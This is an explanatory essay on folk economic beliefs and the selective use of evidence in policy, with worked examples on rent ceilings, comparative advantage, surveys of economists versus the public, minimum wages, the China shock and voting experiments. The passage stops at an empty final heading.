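# Common-sense economics and the selective use of evidence in policy advice

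## What are common-sense economics and selective evidence?

Common-sense economics, also called folk economics or intuitive economics, is reasoning about the economy from everyday intuition, without economic theory or systematic data. People who reason this way tend to conclude that imports cost jobs, that rent ceilings keep housing cheap, and that one side's profit must be another's loss. Many economists reject these conclusions or accept them only under conditions that their proponents rarely mention. Selective evidence arises later, once research on a policy exists and somebody picks, orders or reshapes it to suit a conclusion already reached.

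Ministers employ economists and pay for studies, but they often still go by intuition about economics, as voters might be expected to. This raises the questions of why these intuitions persist and why the evidence given to governments so often fails to correct them.

### Beliefs about the economy

When people think about subjects far from their own lives, they usually start from their own experience and a rough picture of how things work rather than from data or academic research, according to Conversable Economist's blog post *What are folk economic beliefs* (2026). The resulting explicit opinions are folk-economic beliefs. Boyer (2021), in *How People Think about the Economy*, uses this term for widespread beliefs about economic and policy matters among people with no systematic training in economics. The chapter reprints an article by Boyer, an anthropologist, and the political scientist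 Michael Bang Petersen. Their examples include the beliefs that labour is the source of value and that price regulation does what regulators intend. They also include a good deal of zero-sum thinking, such as the belief that we must be losing if foreigners profit from trading with us. Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one party can gain only what another loses.

Under that definition, the beliefs can be true or false, but other writers include only false ones. Kay (2003), in *Galileo and the lure of amateur economics*, describes widely held beliefs that are false, including that new technology destroys jobs and that a country does better to export more and import less. The economist David Henderson, in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *The continuing power of intuitive or do-it-yourself economics (DIYE)*, likewise treats "do-it-yourself economics" as a set of errors. The wider definition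 is more useful because how untrained people reach correct beliefs about rents or tariffs needs explaining as much as how they reach mistaken ones.

Australia prohibited the export of iron ore for years. Henderson argues that the ban arose because officials and their technical advisers sincerely believed the country had very little ore and ought to keep it for Australians, not because of lobbying or vote-catching. So common-sense economics is found not only among people untrained in economics but also among top civil servants and chief executives, who hold it with conviction. The essay's publisher is a free-market think tank, and Henderson's list of mistakes includes the opinion that narrowing the gap between rich and poor should be a primary concern. That opinion is a judgement about what matters, so economics cannot show it to be a factual error.

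Differences in values should be kept separate from differences in belief. Two people can agree that a rent ceiling will reduce the number of homes to let but disagree about whether security for sitting tenants justifies that loss. Boyer and Petersen make the more general point that the economy is a means to ends that people disagree about, so even a badly mistaken belief may happen to produce an outcome that some group has reason to call just.

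Common-sense economics also differs from plain ignorance, because the same few beliefs keep recurring. If people merely lacked information about trade, their opinions ought to be vague or randomly scattered, like lay opinions on quantum mechanics. Ignorance still matters, since someone who understood comparative advantage might well see imports differently, but it cannot explain why people tend to make the same errors. Self-interest explains some of the pattern. A factory worker whose job may move to China has an obvious reason to favour protection, but many people think badly of markets that supply them with cheaper goods. Party loyalty is a somewhat better predictor. In a downturn, supporters of the opposition are much more likely than supporters of the governing party to blame the government. But Boyer and Petersen point out that loyalty explains only why partisans want to blame the government,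 not where they get their ideas about how governments cause downturns.

These beliefs also do not form a theory. The same person can believe that markets are bad for society and be glad that the town has several butchers, because competition keeps the price of meat down. People can hold both beliefs because they can accept the first as true in some sense without working out what it implies.

### A rent ceiling, worked through

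Intuition and economic theory differ on rent control. Suppose that in a small town, households want to rent 200 − R/10 homes at a monthly rent of R, and landlords offer R/10. At a rent of 1,000, households want 100 homes and landlords offer 100. The council then forbids any rent above 800.

The direct effect of a policy is what it would do if everyone went on behaving as before. Here the direct effect, which is also the common-sense forecast, is that the same 100 households stay in the same 100 homes and each pays 200 less a month, saving 20,000 in total. An indirect effect, which economists also call an equilibrium effect, occurs because the policy changes how people behave. At a rent of 800, landlords offer only 80 homes and sell the other 20, move into them or leave them empty, while 120 households want to rent. The shortage of 40 consists of the 20 homes that landlords withdrew and the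 20 extra households that the lower rent attracted. The common-sense forecast is right that tenants who keep their homes pay 200 less, but it leaves out the effects on everyone else.

Whether tenants as a group gain from the rent ceiling depends on who gets the 80 homes. A household's gain from renting is the most it would have paid minus what it does pay. At the market rent, these gains total 50,000 a month. If the 80 homes go to the households that value them most, the total rises to 64,000, and the ceiling has moved money from landlords to tenants, though fewer homes are let. If a lottery allocates the homes among the 120 households that want one at 800, the total is 48,000, and tenants as a group are slightly worse off than before the ceiling.

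This result assumes, first, that the ceiling is below the market rent. A ceiling at or above it causes no shortage, as Macmillan's *Price Ceilings* notes. Landlords must also be able to withdraw homes. If the town had 100 homes to let whatever the rent, all 100 would stay let at 800, the shortage would be 20, and sitting tenants would get the full promised saving. This describes many towns fairly well over a few months but poorly over a decade. Landlords must also compete. A single owner of all the homes, facing the same costs and demand, would maximise profit by letting about 67 of them at about 1,333, and a ceiling of 800 would then raise the number let to 80. Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the council enforces the rule and that landlords neither skimp on repairs nor take payments on the side.

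A rent ceiling can cause harm even if no one loses a home. OpenStax's *Price Ceilings and Price Floors* gives the example of a city that holds rent at its old level of 500 after demand has grown. Landlords still offer 15,000 apartments while households look for 19,000, and the city goes without the additional apartments that a higher rent would have brought onto the market. The size of such losses in real cities can only be determined by measuring them.

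### Opportunity cost and comparative advantage

The opportunity cost of something is what one gives up to have it. OpenStax's *Absolute and Comparative Advantage* gives an example in which a ton of copper takes two hours of work to produce in Zambia and a bushel of corn takes one. The opportunity cost of a ton of copper is therefore two bushels of corn, regardless of copper's price.

Economists base their case for trade on the same idea. It refutes the belief, on Boyer and Petersen's list, that a country cannot gain by importing what it could make itself. The first two columns of figures below come from Saylor Academy's *Comparative Advantage*, and dividing those figures gives the other two.

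| | Hours for 1 kg of tomatoes | Hours for 1 litre of beer | Cost of 1 kg of tomatoes | Cost of 1 litre of beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 6 | 3 | 2 litres of beer | 0.5 kg of tomatoes |
| Mexico | 2 | 2 | 1 litre of beer | 1 kg of tomatoes |

Mexican workers produce both beer and tomatoes faster than Guatemalan workers, which economists call an absolute advantage. Contrary to common sense, Mexico can still gain from buying Guatemalan beer, because producing a litre of beer means giving up a kilogram of tomatoes in Mexico but only half a kilogram in Guatemala. Guatemala therefore has the lower opportunity cost in beer, which gives it a comparative advantage in that good, and Mexico has a comparative advantage in tomatoes for the same reason.

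Suppose Guatemala moves six hours of work from tomatoes to beer, losing 1 kg of tomatoes and gaining 2 litres of beer. Mexico moves three hours from beer to tomatoes, losing 1.5 litres of beer and gaining 1.5 kg of tomatoes. The two countries then swap 1.5 litres of Guatemalan beer for 1 kg of Mexican tomatoes. Guatemala ends up with half a litre more beer and Mexico with half a kilogram more tomatoes, and neither has less of the other good or has worked any extra hours. Any exchange rate between 1 and 2 litres of beer per kilogram of tomatoes would leave both countries better off, so the trade is not zero-sum.

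The table is limited because it treats each country as a single household and assumes that a tomato grower can immediately become a brewer. A Guatemalan grower who cannot switch may lose their livelihood even though the country as a whole gains, and in that grower's case the belief that imports eliminate jobs is correct.

### What people and governments do with evidence

Theory gives the direction of these effects under stated assumptions, but estimating their size takes research, which people may interpret with bias. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. A driver convinced that petrol stations raise their prices before every public holiday, for example, remembers the holidays when they did and forgets the rest. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, as when a buyer in love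 with a house treats the surveyor's warning about damp as a formality. The two often occur together, but an investor who expects a crash and notices only bad news shows confirmation bias without wanting a crash. A special case, biased assimilation, is judging a study's quality by whether its result agrees with one's prior view. For example, a coffee drinker who criticises the sample size in a study linking coffee to heart disease seldom checks the sample size in a study that finds no link.

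Unlike those habits of private thought, selective citation happens in front of others. A person presents the studies that support a conclusion and leaves out comparable ones that do not. A used-car seller does the equivalent by showing the buyer two clean garage reports and withholding a third that lists faults.

Commissioned research is research that a government or other client orders, and usually pays for, on a question the client helps to set. It is reasonable when the client needs the findings to make a decision, as when a family hires a surveyor before buying a house. It becomes a problem when the client has already decided and wants a report to justify the decision. Critics of government use the term policy-based evidence making for ordering or reshaping research to support a policy already decided. Anne Glover gave an invented example while she was chief scientific adviser at the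 European Commission, which Parkhurst (2017) quotes in *The politics of evidence*. A commissioner decides over the weekend that the EU should ban credit cards because they cause personal debt, and on Monday asks the director general to find the evidence for it.

Willis (2006), in *Scientific Advice, Risk and Evidence Based Policy Making*, defended a government's right to act without evidence. Phil Willis chaired the science and technology committee of the British House of Commons, and cited the ban on fox hunting as a policy with a mainly political or ideological basis. The committee would not accept ministers claiming evidence that did not exist, or having evidence "commissioned, published or cited in a biased way" to affirm a decision.

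### Four different acts

Complaints about the abuse of evidence tend to conflate different faults. Parkhurst sorts the technical faults by whether they arise in the creation, selection or interpretation of evidence. It is useful to divide creation further into ordering a study and altering one, because these are very different acts. The four resulting categories require different kinds of proof.

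Misreading a study means drawing a conclusion that its data do not support. This is often an innocent mistake, and anyone with the data can catch it. Admirers of Senegal's early campaign against HIV credited it with the country's low infection rate. Senegal's estimated adult rate in 2010 was 0.7 per cent, which looks impressive beside Tanzania's 6.1 per cent. Parkhurst instead compared Senegal with its neighbours, including Mauritania, which had no comparable campaign and a rate of 0.8 per cent.

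Choosing among studies is harder to catch, because every study cited may be sound and accurately reported, and the reader has to look for the ones left out. An author can both misrepresent studies and cite them selectively, as Goldacre (2011) showed in a column on a paper by Aric Sigman about the dangers of day care for small children. Sigman's paper misrepresented individual studies, which a critic could establish by reading them. It also cited only studies that supported Sigman's side, which is normally much harder to prove, but Sigman admitted it. Choosing among outcomes can have the same effect. Supporters of a new airport runway cite good research on economic growth, opponents cite good research on noise, and each side calls its policy evidence-based.

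Commissioning a study is an abuse only when the client also dictates the conclusion, and the signs of this are in the brief and the timing. A British review of government pilot schemes, quoted in the official reply in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Select Committee on Science and Technology First Special Report*, gives a workable test. The review advises officials not to run a pilot when the policy is already "cast in stone", because the pilot would be redundant.

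Altering a study means changing its methods, data or findings to suit somebody's purpose. Researchers can do this themselves. Parkhurst discusses internal documents indicating that the tobacco company Philip Morris changed its protocols and adjusted its data after early results on cigarette additives showed harm. Undue influence occurs when a client, for policy reasons, presses researchers to change their methods, findings or publication, rather than helping them make the work more relevant or accurate. For example, a ministry exerts undue influence if it asks a researcher to drop a table because it embarrasses the minister, but not if it points out that the table misstates the benefit rules. Readers of the finished report can rarely tell which happened, because the proof is in earlier drafts, raw data or the accounts of the people involved.

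Real disputes can involve both selecting evidence and altering it. The criminologist Tim Hope told the Commons committee that the Home Office had commissioned two case studies of burglary reduction and written up only one, presumably the one with the better result. He also said that it had manipulated data to make the findings look more favourable. Either allegation could be true without the other. Willis called allegations of this sort serious and said that someone should investigate them, but that the committee had no authority to do so.

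## How far do the public and economists disagree, and who is right?

The public and economists disagree sharply about trade, profits and prices, and much less about education or regulation. The fullest comparison is the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, run by the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University. Interviewers telephoned 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists and asked both groups the same 37 questions. Caplan (2001) reports in *What Makes People Think like Economists?* that the survey sampled the public by random dialling and drew the economists at random from members of the American Economic Association who held a doctorate, worked full-time as economists and specialised in domestic policy.

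In each of eighteen questions, respondents rated a possible reason why the economy was "not doing better than it is" as a major reason (2), a minor reason (1) or no reason at all (0). These are some of the average scores.

| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.17 |
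| There are too many immigrants | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| The government regulates business too much | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.57 | 1.63 |

The public was wrong about foreign aid. Aid took about 1 per cent of the federal budget, according to Caplan's *Straight Talk About Economic Literacy*, so it could hardly have held the American economy back. The answers about jobs moving overseas are harder to judge right or wrong, because "major reason" combines an estimate of how many jobs moved with a judgement about how much each one matters.

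The survey also asked why petrol prices had recently risen. Among the public, 74 per cent blamed oil companies trying to increase their profits, while 89 per cent of the economists pointed to supply and demand. As Caplan explains it, economists expect firms to be greedy every year, so greed cannot account for prices that rise in one year and fall in the next.

### Are the economists biased?

Critics may reply that the economists are the ones who are biased. Economists earn more than most people and have safer jobs, 95 per cent of those in the survey were men, and outsiders often suspect them of right-wing views. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan tested these suspicions using respondents' answers about their own circumstances and politics.

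Caplan estimated what a person of average income, job security, party and so on would think after taking a doctorate in economics. Suppose the public averages 1.5 on some question, economists average 0.5, and this person would score 0.7. Circumstances and politics then account for 0.2 of the one-point gap, and the other 0.8 is associated with the training. Caplan found that self-interest explained less than 20 per cent of the actual gap. Allowing for ideology made the gap slightly wider, because the economists leaned mildly to the left (38 per cent were Democrats and 20 per cent Republicans, against 34 and 30 per cent of the public). With other characteristics held equal, rich people outside the profession agreed with economists no more than poor people did.

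This refutes the cruder charges, but it does not show that the remaining 80 per cent is knowledge, since it includes everything else that sets economists apart, such as the habits of mind that graduate schools teach and the kind of person who applies to them. Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, found that the effect of economic training shrank but stayed large when the analysis controlled for general education.

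The finding on job security also fits awkwardly with Caplan's interpretation. Laypeople with the safest jobs agreed with economists more than those with the least safe jobs did, and the gap was as large as that between people two steps apart on a seven-step scale of schooling. Caplan suspects that people with secure jobs are more cheerful about everything. Alternatively, people who could lose their jobs may be thinking of costs that people with tenure can overlook.

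### Later surveys

Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, found an average gap of 35 percentage points between economists and the public over 19 policy statements. The economists were 41 senior academics whom the University of Chicago's business school polls regularly, and the public's answers came from a telephone survey that reaches about 1,000 households at a time. The two groups were 5 points apart on school vouchers and 70 points apart on whether a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy standards for cars. Among the public, 76 per cent thought "Buy American" rules for government purchases significantly helped manufacturing employment, compared with 11 per cent of the economists.

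Matching the two groups on politics changed little. Democrats with some trust in markets, whose general attitudes were closest to the panel's, still differed from it by 30 points. Schooling made little difference either. In *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans*, an earlier draft with an average gap of 37 points, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) found a gap of 37 points for people with at most a high-school education and 32 for those with a graduate degree. Having taken an economics class made no difference. Caplan estimated a much larger effect of schooling, with the gap falling from 133 per cent of its average size among the least educated to 77 per cent among the most educated. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because Caplan held other characteristics fixed, used different questions, and defined the least educated as people who had left school by the eighth grade.

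In one wave of the survey, Sapienza and Zingales then had interviewers open three questions with the words "Nearly all economic experts agree that". The appendix to *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans* compares the answers with those from a wave without the opening. With those words, agreement that a carbon tax is cheaper rose from 23 to 26 per cent, a change that sampling error alone could produce. Agreement that Americans were better off with NAFTA, the North American Free Trade Agreement, rose from 46 to 51 per cent. Agreement that hardly anyone can consistently predict a share price fell from 55 to 43 per cent.

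The two economists' conclusion that missing knowledge does not explain the gap goes further than the experiment allows. The interviewers told people what economists think but not why, so the experiment measured how far people defer to economists. An explanation of comparative advantage might have changed more minds.

A decade later the Economics Observatory published a comparison of the public's and the Chicago panel's answers to ten newer statements. The average gap was 0.25, or 25 points. The gap was widest on banning price gouging (charging an excessive price during a shortage), followed by "greedflation", the idea that dominant companies' use of their market power was a significant cause of high inflation. The two groups gave almost the same answers on whether national policy should secure supplies of semiconductors.

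The public sample was 100 people from an online panel, 71 of them under 45. The distances also leave out everyone who was uncertain or had no opinion. On price gouging, that excluded 60 of the 100, so the public figure comes from about 40 people and has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. Sapienza and Zingales included the undecided when calculating the share who agreed. Doing the same with the newer data gives different results, as the last column shows.

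| Statement | Economists who agree, of those with an opinion | Public who agree, of those with an opinion | Gap in points | Gap in points, counting the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban price gouging | 7% | 80% | 73 | 27 |
| Greedflation is a significant factor | 12% | 66% | 54 | 24 |
| Secure semiconductor supplies | 100% | 95% | 5 | 37 |
| Average of all ten statements | 58% | 68% | 25 | 15 |

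Semiconductors now have the widest gap of the ten issues, because most economists favoured the policy and most of the public had no view. The fall from 35 points to 25 is therefore not evidence that the public and economists agree more than before. It is useful to distinguish issues on which people hold the opposite opinion to economists, such as price gouging, from issues on which they have not made up their minds.

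### Do the two groups answer the same question?

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks if economists and the public understood the statements differently, and sometimes the statements themselves differed. Sapienza and Zingales simplified the economists' wording for the public, which sometimes removed an important condition. The economists considered ending tax deductions for interest on mortgages and other personal loans, with tax rates cut so that total revenue did not rise and each income group's tax burden stayed the same. Some 89 per cent thought people would then make more efficient financing decisions. The public heard only about ending the mortgage deduction, and 36 per cent thought it would lead to better decisions. Respondents who assumed they would pay more tax were reacting sensibly to the question they heard.

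Even when economists and the public are asked the same question, economists tend to assume that other things stay equal, while the public judges the policy as a government would probably carry it out. An economist comparing a carbon tax with car standards, for example, is likely to assume that the government will return the revenue fairly. Sapienza and Zingales asked supporters of car standards whether they would switch to a petrol tax if the government promised to cut their other taxes by as much as it cost them. Only 17 per cent said they would. Among those who would not, 51 per cent said they did not trust the government to return the money, and 14 per cent said they did not trust experts. Supporters had not overlooked the cost of standards either, since 70 per cent of the public expected standards to make cars more expensive.

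The reasons people give after refusing an offer may be rationalisations. But a second result supports the explanation. Members of the public who trusted the government were more likely to favour the carbon tax, while trust made no such difference among the economists.

Economists also read survey questions more literally than the public does. Among economists, 92 per cent agreed that the stimulus act of 2009 had lowered unemployment, but only 53 per cent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, 46 per cent agreed with the first statement and 43 per cent with the second, perhaps because people took both as asking whether the act had been a good idea.

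Economists and the public can also misunderstand each other when economists add up gains and losses. Suppose a trade agreement gives 10 people 1,000 each and costs 90 people 50 each. The group gains 5,500 in total, so an economist can correctly report an average gain of 55 per person even though nine in ten people lost money. Of those who told Sapienza and Zingales that NAFTA had left the average citizen worse off, 20 per cent explained their answer by saying that they were worse off themselves.

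A large gap remains even when economists and the public answer identical questions. Nordhaus and Rivers (2023), in *The People and the Experts*, asked 2,056 Americans and 36 members of the Chicago panel the same questions. On a scale from −1 (complete disagreement with the expert view) to +1 (complete agreement), the economists averaged 0.62 and the public −0.04 on whether the long-run gains from free trade far outweigh its harm to domestic employment. That question still requires people to weigh one group's gains against another's losses, but the public also did poorly on questions that require no such judgement. For example, only 22 per cent knew that bond prices fall when interest rates rise.

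Nordhaus and Rivers also found that about a quarter of answers were "don't know", and that about 15 per cent of people changed sides when the question was reversed. These results suggest that many voters hold their economic opinions quite loosely, whereas Caplan describes voters as confidently embracing misconceptions.

Economists know less about the public than they tend to suppose. *The Knowledge Gap in Economics*, by Dekker and Kuchař, examines the questionnaires behind the common complaint that people are economically illiterate. A German survey asked 1,314 adults to choose the term for the knowledge people gain through training and experience. Only 15 per cent chose "human capital", but the 57 per cent who chose "educational capital" and the 25 per cent who chose "knowledge capital" understood the idea and lacked only the jargon. Only 3 per cent could pick out the average monthly income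 of a German household, a figure few people need. People know much more about their own pay, their neighbours' jobs and local prices, which the questionnaires seldom cover.

Dekker and Kuchař also discuss British interviews in which researchers told people that unemployment stood at 4.1 per cent. Many refused to believe it because they thought the rate was the share of all working-age adults without a job, which would have been about 25 per cent. The official rate leaves out people who are not looking for work. Once they learned the official definition, some rejected it, arguing that a bad job with too few hours should not count fully as employment. That is a reasonable dispute about what to measure, and economists will miss it if they notice only the factual mistake.

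### Rent control

Caplan argues that once the charges of bias against economists fail, we should trust them as we ordinarily trust experts. That is a sound starting point, but how much weight a consensus deserves depends on why economists agree. They may agree because many of them have measured an effect or because they all learned the same model. Rent control, minimum wages and imports are good test cases because economists had firm views on all three before the best measurements existed.

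On rent control, the evidence mostly supports the economists. *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (Kholodilin, 2024) reviews the published empirical studies. There were 112 of them, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Rent Control* (2024), an article from California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housebuilding. Controls lower rents in the homes they cover. According to the summary in the National Association of Home Builders' *New Review Spotlights the Unintended Consequences of Rent Control* (2024), they also tend to reduce the supply of housing, raise rents in uncontrolled homes, lower the quality of controlled ones and discourage tenants from moving.

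*Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research*, from the IEA, a free-market think tank, covers 16 studies of rental supply. Of these, 12 found that rent control reduced supply, 3 found no effect and 1 found an increase. This count shows the usual direction of the effect but not its size. The laws also differ greatly, from Glasgow's in 1968 to Berlin's in 2021. An earlier overview with the same title, from DIW Berlin, found studies for only 18 countries.

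In 1994 San Francisco's voters extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. In *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) compared these buildings with similar ones built slightly too late to be covered. Tenants in the controlled buildings became more likely to stay at their address. But their landlords cut the rental housing they supplied by 15 per cent, partly by selling to owner-occupiers and redeveloping, which raised rents across the city by an estimated 5 per cent. The common-sense view that rent control helps tenants was right for sitting tenants but wrong for people who looked for a home later. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, asks governments to weigh all such costs and benefits before they decide.

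### Minimum wages

Economists were once nearly as united on minimum wages. In a survey that Kearl and colleagues published in 1979, about nine in ten agreed, some with provisos, that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers. The reasoning is the same as for rents. If the law raises the price of labour, employers buy less of it. Caplan uses this example, attributing high European unemployment to voters who see no link between artificially high wages and lost jobs.

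Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, tested the prediction. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border before and after the rise. Average employment per restaurant, in full-time equivalents, rose from 20.4 to 21.0 in New Jersey and fell from 23.3 to 21.2 in Pennsylvania. Neumark and Wascher (2000) challenged the result with payroll records that showed a relative fall in New Jersey employment. Card and Krueger replied the same year with official payroll data and found little or no effect.

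A minimum wage can leave employment unchanged, or even raise it, when employers have some power to set pay. Suppose a café can find 10 workers at 10 an hour but must pay all of them 11 to attract an eleventh. The eleventh adds 21 to the hourly wage bill, 11 for the new worker and 1 more for each of the other 10. If each worker brings in 18 an hour, the café stops at 10 workers. With a legal minimum of 11, it has to pay everyone 11 anyway, so an eleventh worker adds only 11 to the bill and is worth hiring. A minimum above 18 would make every job unprofitable. Whether a minimum wage raises or lowers employment therefore depends on its level and on how much choice of employer workers have.

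Later research covers many more cases. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer, 2019) examined 138 increases in American states between 1979 and 2016. Over five years, the number of jobs lost below each new minimum about equalled the number gained at or just above it. But *Myth or Measurement?* (Neumark and Shirley, 2022), a review of the American literature, found that the main estimate in 79 per cent of studies was a fall in employment, with the clearest evidence for teenagers and the less educated. Large increases are especially contentious, and two teams of researchers reached conflicting results on Seattle's.

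Moderate minimum-wage increases have eliminated far fewer jobs than the older consensus implied, and may have eliminated none overall. Economists' opinions have changed with the evidence. In 2013, about a third of the Chicago panel agreed that a federal minimum of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and about a third disagreed. Nordhaus and Rivers left their minimum-wage question out of their main index of economic knowledge, which excludes questions that are controversial among experts or involve values. A layperson who said in 1979 that a modest minimum wage would not destroy many jobs would have had a good case, even though nearly all economists would have disagreed.

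### Import competition

Public opinion on trade depends on the question asked. Steelman (2016) reports in *Why Do Economists and the Public Disagree?* that in 2016 most Americans (58 per cent) saw foreign trade as more an opportunity for growth than a threat, yet supporters of higher taxes on Chinese goods outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Economists used to answer the fear that imports cost jobs by saying that displaced workers would find other work fairly soon and that the country as a whole would gain.

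Research on the "China shock", the surge of Chinese exports from the 1990s onwards, undermined the first part of that answer. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local labour markets in the United States by how much Chinese competition their industries faced. It used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate China's growing capacity from changes in American demand. The more exposed places had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) put the total job loss from Chinese competition at 2.0 to 2.4 million between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. *On the Persistence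 of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the damage was still detectable in 2019, about a decade after the surge had levelled off.

Comparisons between places cannot by themselves show the effect on the whole country, because they miss any gains that exposed and unexposed places share equally, such as cheaper Chinese parts for manufacturers or cheaper furniture for consumers. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, used a model of the whole economy to include these effects. They estimated that the China shock eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs and raised American welfare overall by about 0.2 per cent. The welfare estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how easily workers move between jobs and regions, but it is consistent with the older theory that the country as a whole gains from trade.

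The public was therefore right that imports from China put many people out of work, and economists had been too confident that those people would soon recover. The evidence gives less support to the belief that the country as a whole lost. The usual economic case for trade is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In the places that Autor, Dorn and Hanson studied, government payments for unemployment, disability and health care rose but replaced only a small part of the lost earnings. People there who judged trade on the assumption that nobody would compensate them were largely correct.

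## Why do people judge a policy by its first effect?

San Francisco's rent control helped existing tenants at first and hurt other renters only after landlords responded to it. In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2016) propose a general explanation for why people misjudge such policies. They argue that voters notice a policy's direct effect but underestimate its indirect effects, because they underestimate how much other people will change their behaviour in response. Such voters will favour some policies that help at first but do more harm later, and reject some that do the reverse.

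Widening a road, for example, shortens trips for drivers who already use it, until the shorter trips attract more drivers. A carbon tax raises prices immediately, but its benefit comes only as people burn less fuel. The bias does not always lead to a mistake. Someone who ignored indirect effects would still rank two policies correctly whenever those effects were small or favored the same policy as the direct effects.

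This mistake is hard to identify in real politics because people can reasonably disagree about which policy is better. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore designed two games in which the better choice is known.

### A tax that lowers every payoff

Suppose two farmers share a stream. Each can cooperate by fencing their cattle away from the water, or defect by letting them foul it. A fence costs its owner 2 and is worth 6 to the other farmer. The council is considering a tax of 4 on any farmer who defects and 1 on any farmer who cooperates, and it would not return the money to either of them. The farmers are an illustration, but the numbers come from the experiment.

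| What the two farmers do | One farmer's payoff without the tax | The same farmer's payoff with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| This farmer cooperates, the other defects | −2 | −3 |
| This farmer defects, the other cooperates | 6 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | −4 |

Without the tax, a farmer gets 2 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 0, although each would get 4 if both cooperated. This is a Prisoners' Dilemma. The tax lowers every payoff, but it lowers the payoffs from defecting by more. A farmer now gets 1 more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both put up fences and get 3. Dal Bó and colleagues call the taxed version the Harmony Game. The tax has this effect whenever the charge for defecting exceeds the charge for cooperating by more than the cost of the fence.

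The gain of 3 has three parts. The direct effect is a loss of 4 for each farmer if both keep defecting. A farmer's own switch to cooperating recovers 1 of that, and the other farmer's switch adds 6. A voter who expects the other farmer to keep defecting leaves out the 6, forecasts a loss of 3, and therefore votes against a tax that would have made both farmers better off.

A voter can foresee much of the change in the other player's behavior and still vote the wrong way. If a voter will play sensibly in both games and expects the tax to raise the other player's probability of cooperating by *d*, the voter's expected gain from the tax is −3 + 6*d*, which is positive only if *d* is more than one half. A voter who expects a rise of 40 percentage points therefore expects to lose 0.6 and votes against the tax.

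### What the students chose

Dal Bó and colleagues recruited 768 students at Berkeley and Brown, two selective American universities. Most began with five rounds of the Prisoners' Dilemma, each against a different person. The experimenters called the two actions 1 and 2, and added 5 to every payoff to make them all positive. The students then joined new groups of six and, in most sessions, voted on which game to play for the next five rounds. They could see both payoff tables and take as long as they liked to decide. In some sessions the majority decided, and in others the computer followed the vote of one member picked at random. In control sessions nobody voted and the computer chose the game, which showed how people behave in each game.

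Players behaved much as the theory predicts. In the control sessions that began with the Prisoners' Dilemma, they later cooperated 92 per cent of the time in the Harmony Game and 16 per cent of the time in the Prisoners' Dilemma. Across all sessions, those who played the Harmony Game in the second half earned about 30 per cent more in that half than those who played the Prisoners' Dilemma. Yet 53.6 per cent of voters chose the Prisoners' Dilemma. With 528 voters, that share is not clearly above one half, so calling it a majority means little. It is striking, though, that about half of these students chose the game that would pay them less, since none would have done so if they had forecast correctly.

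After the vote, the experimenters paid students for accurate forecasts of how often people cooperate in each game. Those who had started with the Prisoners' Dilemma expected the tax to raise cooperation by 35 points on average, less than half the true figure of 76. Even the students who voted for the Prisoners' Dilemma expected a rise of about 20 points, so they underrated the indirect effect but did not ignore it. This counts against the simpler theory that these voters assume other people choose at random in any game. If they did, they would have expected no rise.

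Some students may also have failed to foresee that they themselves would switch from defecting to cooperating. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that about a third did, though this figure is imprecise and depends on a model of how people vote. The tax looks worthwhile to a student who makes this further mistake only if it raises other people's cooperation by more than 67 points.

In sessions that began with the Harmony Game, half the students still voted to leave it for the Prisoners' Dilemma, so habit does not explain the votes. Dislike of the word "tax" does not explain them either, because the instructions in those sessions referred to a subsidy. But the students gave their forecasts after voting, and may have adjusted them to justify their votes.

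To deal with that, the researchers ran another experiment, in which 192 students each played against a computer that copied earlier players' choices. The researchers fixed each student's own action in both games, so that only the other side's behaviour was uncertain. Half the students saw figures from earlier groups in which 50 per cent had cooperated in each game. The other half saw figures from groups in which 17 per cent had cooperated in the Prisoners' Dilemma and 83 per cent in the Harmony Game. All the figures were true, and the researchers assigned them to students at random.

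Students who saw equal rates expected the tax to raise cooperation by 20 points, and 76 per cent of them voted for the Prisoners' Dilemma over the tax. Those who saw the large difference expected a rise of 36 points, and only 42 per cent voted for the Prisoners' Dilemma. This is good evidence that forecasts drive votes. The equal rates were true figures, and a student who took them at face value was reasoning correctly, but they came from an unrepresentative pair of groups. They were enough to turn a majority for the tax into a large majority against it.

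Experience helped students choose better. In sessions where they voted again before each of the last five rounds, the share choosing the Prisoners' Dilemma fell from 51 to 28 per cent. Most of those who still chose it at the end had already played the Harmony Game, and most of that group had seen enough cooperation there to know that the Harmony Game paid better.

### From students to real policy

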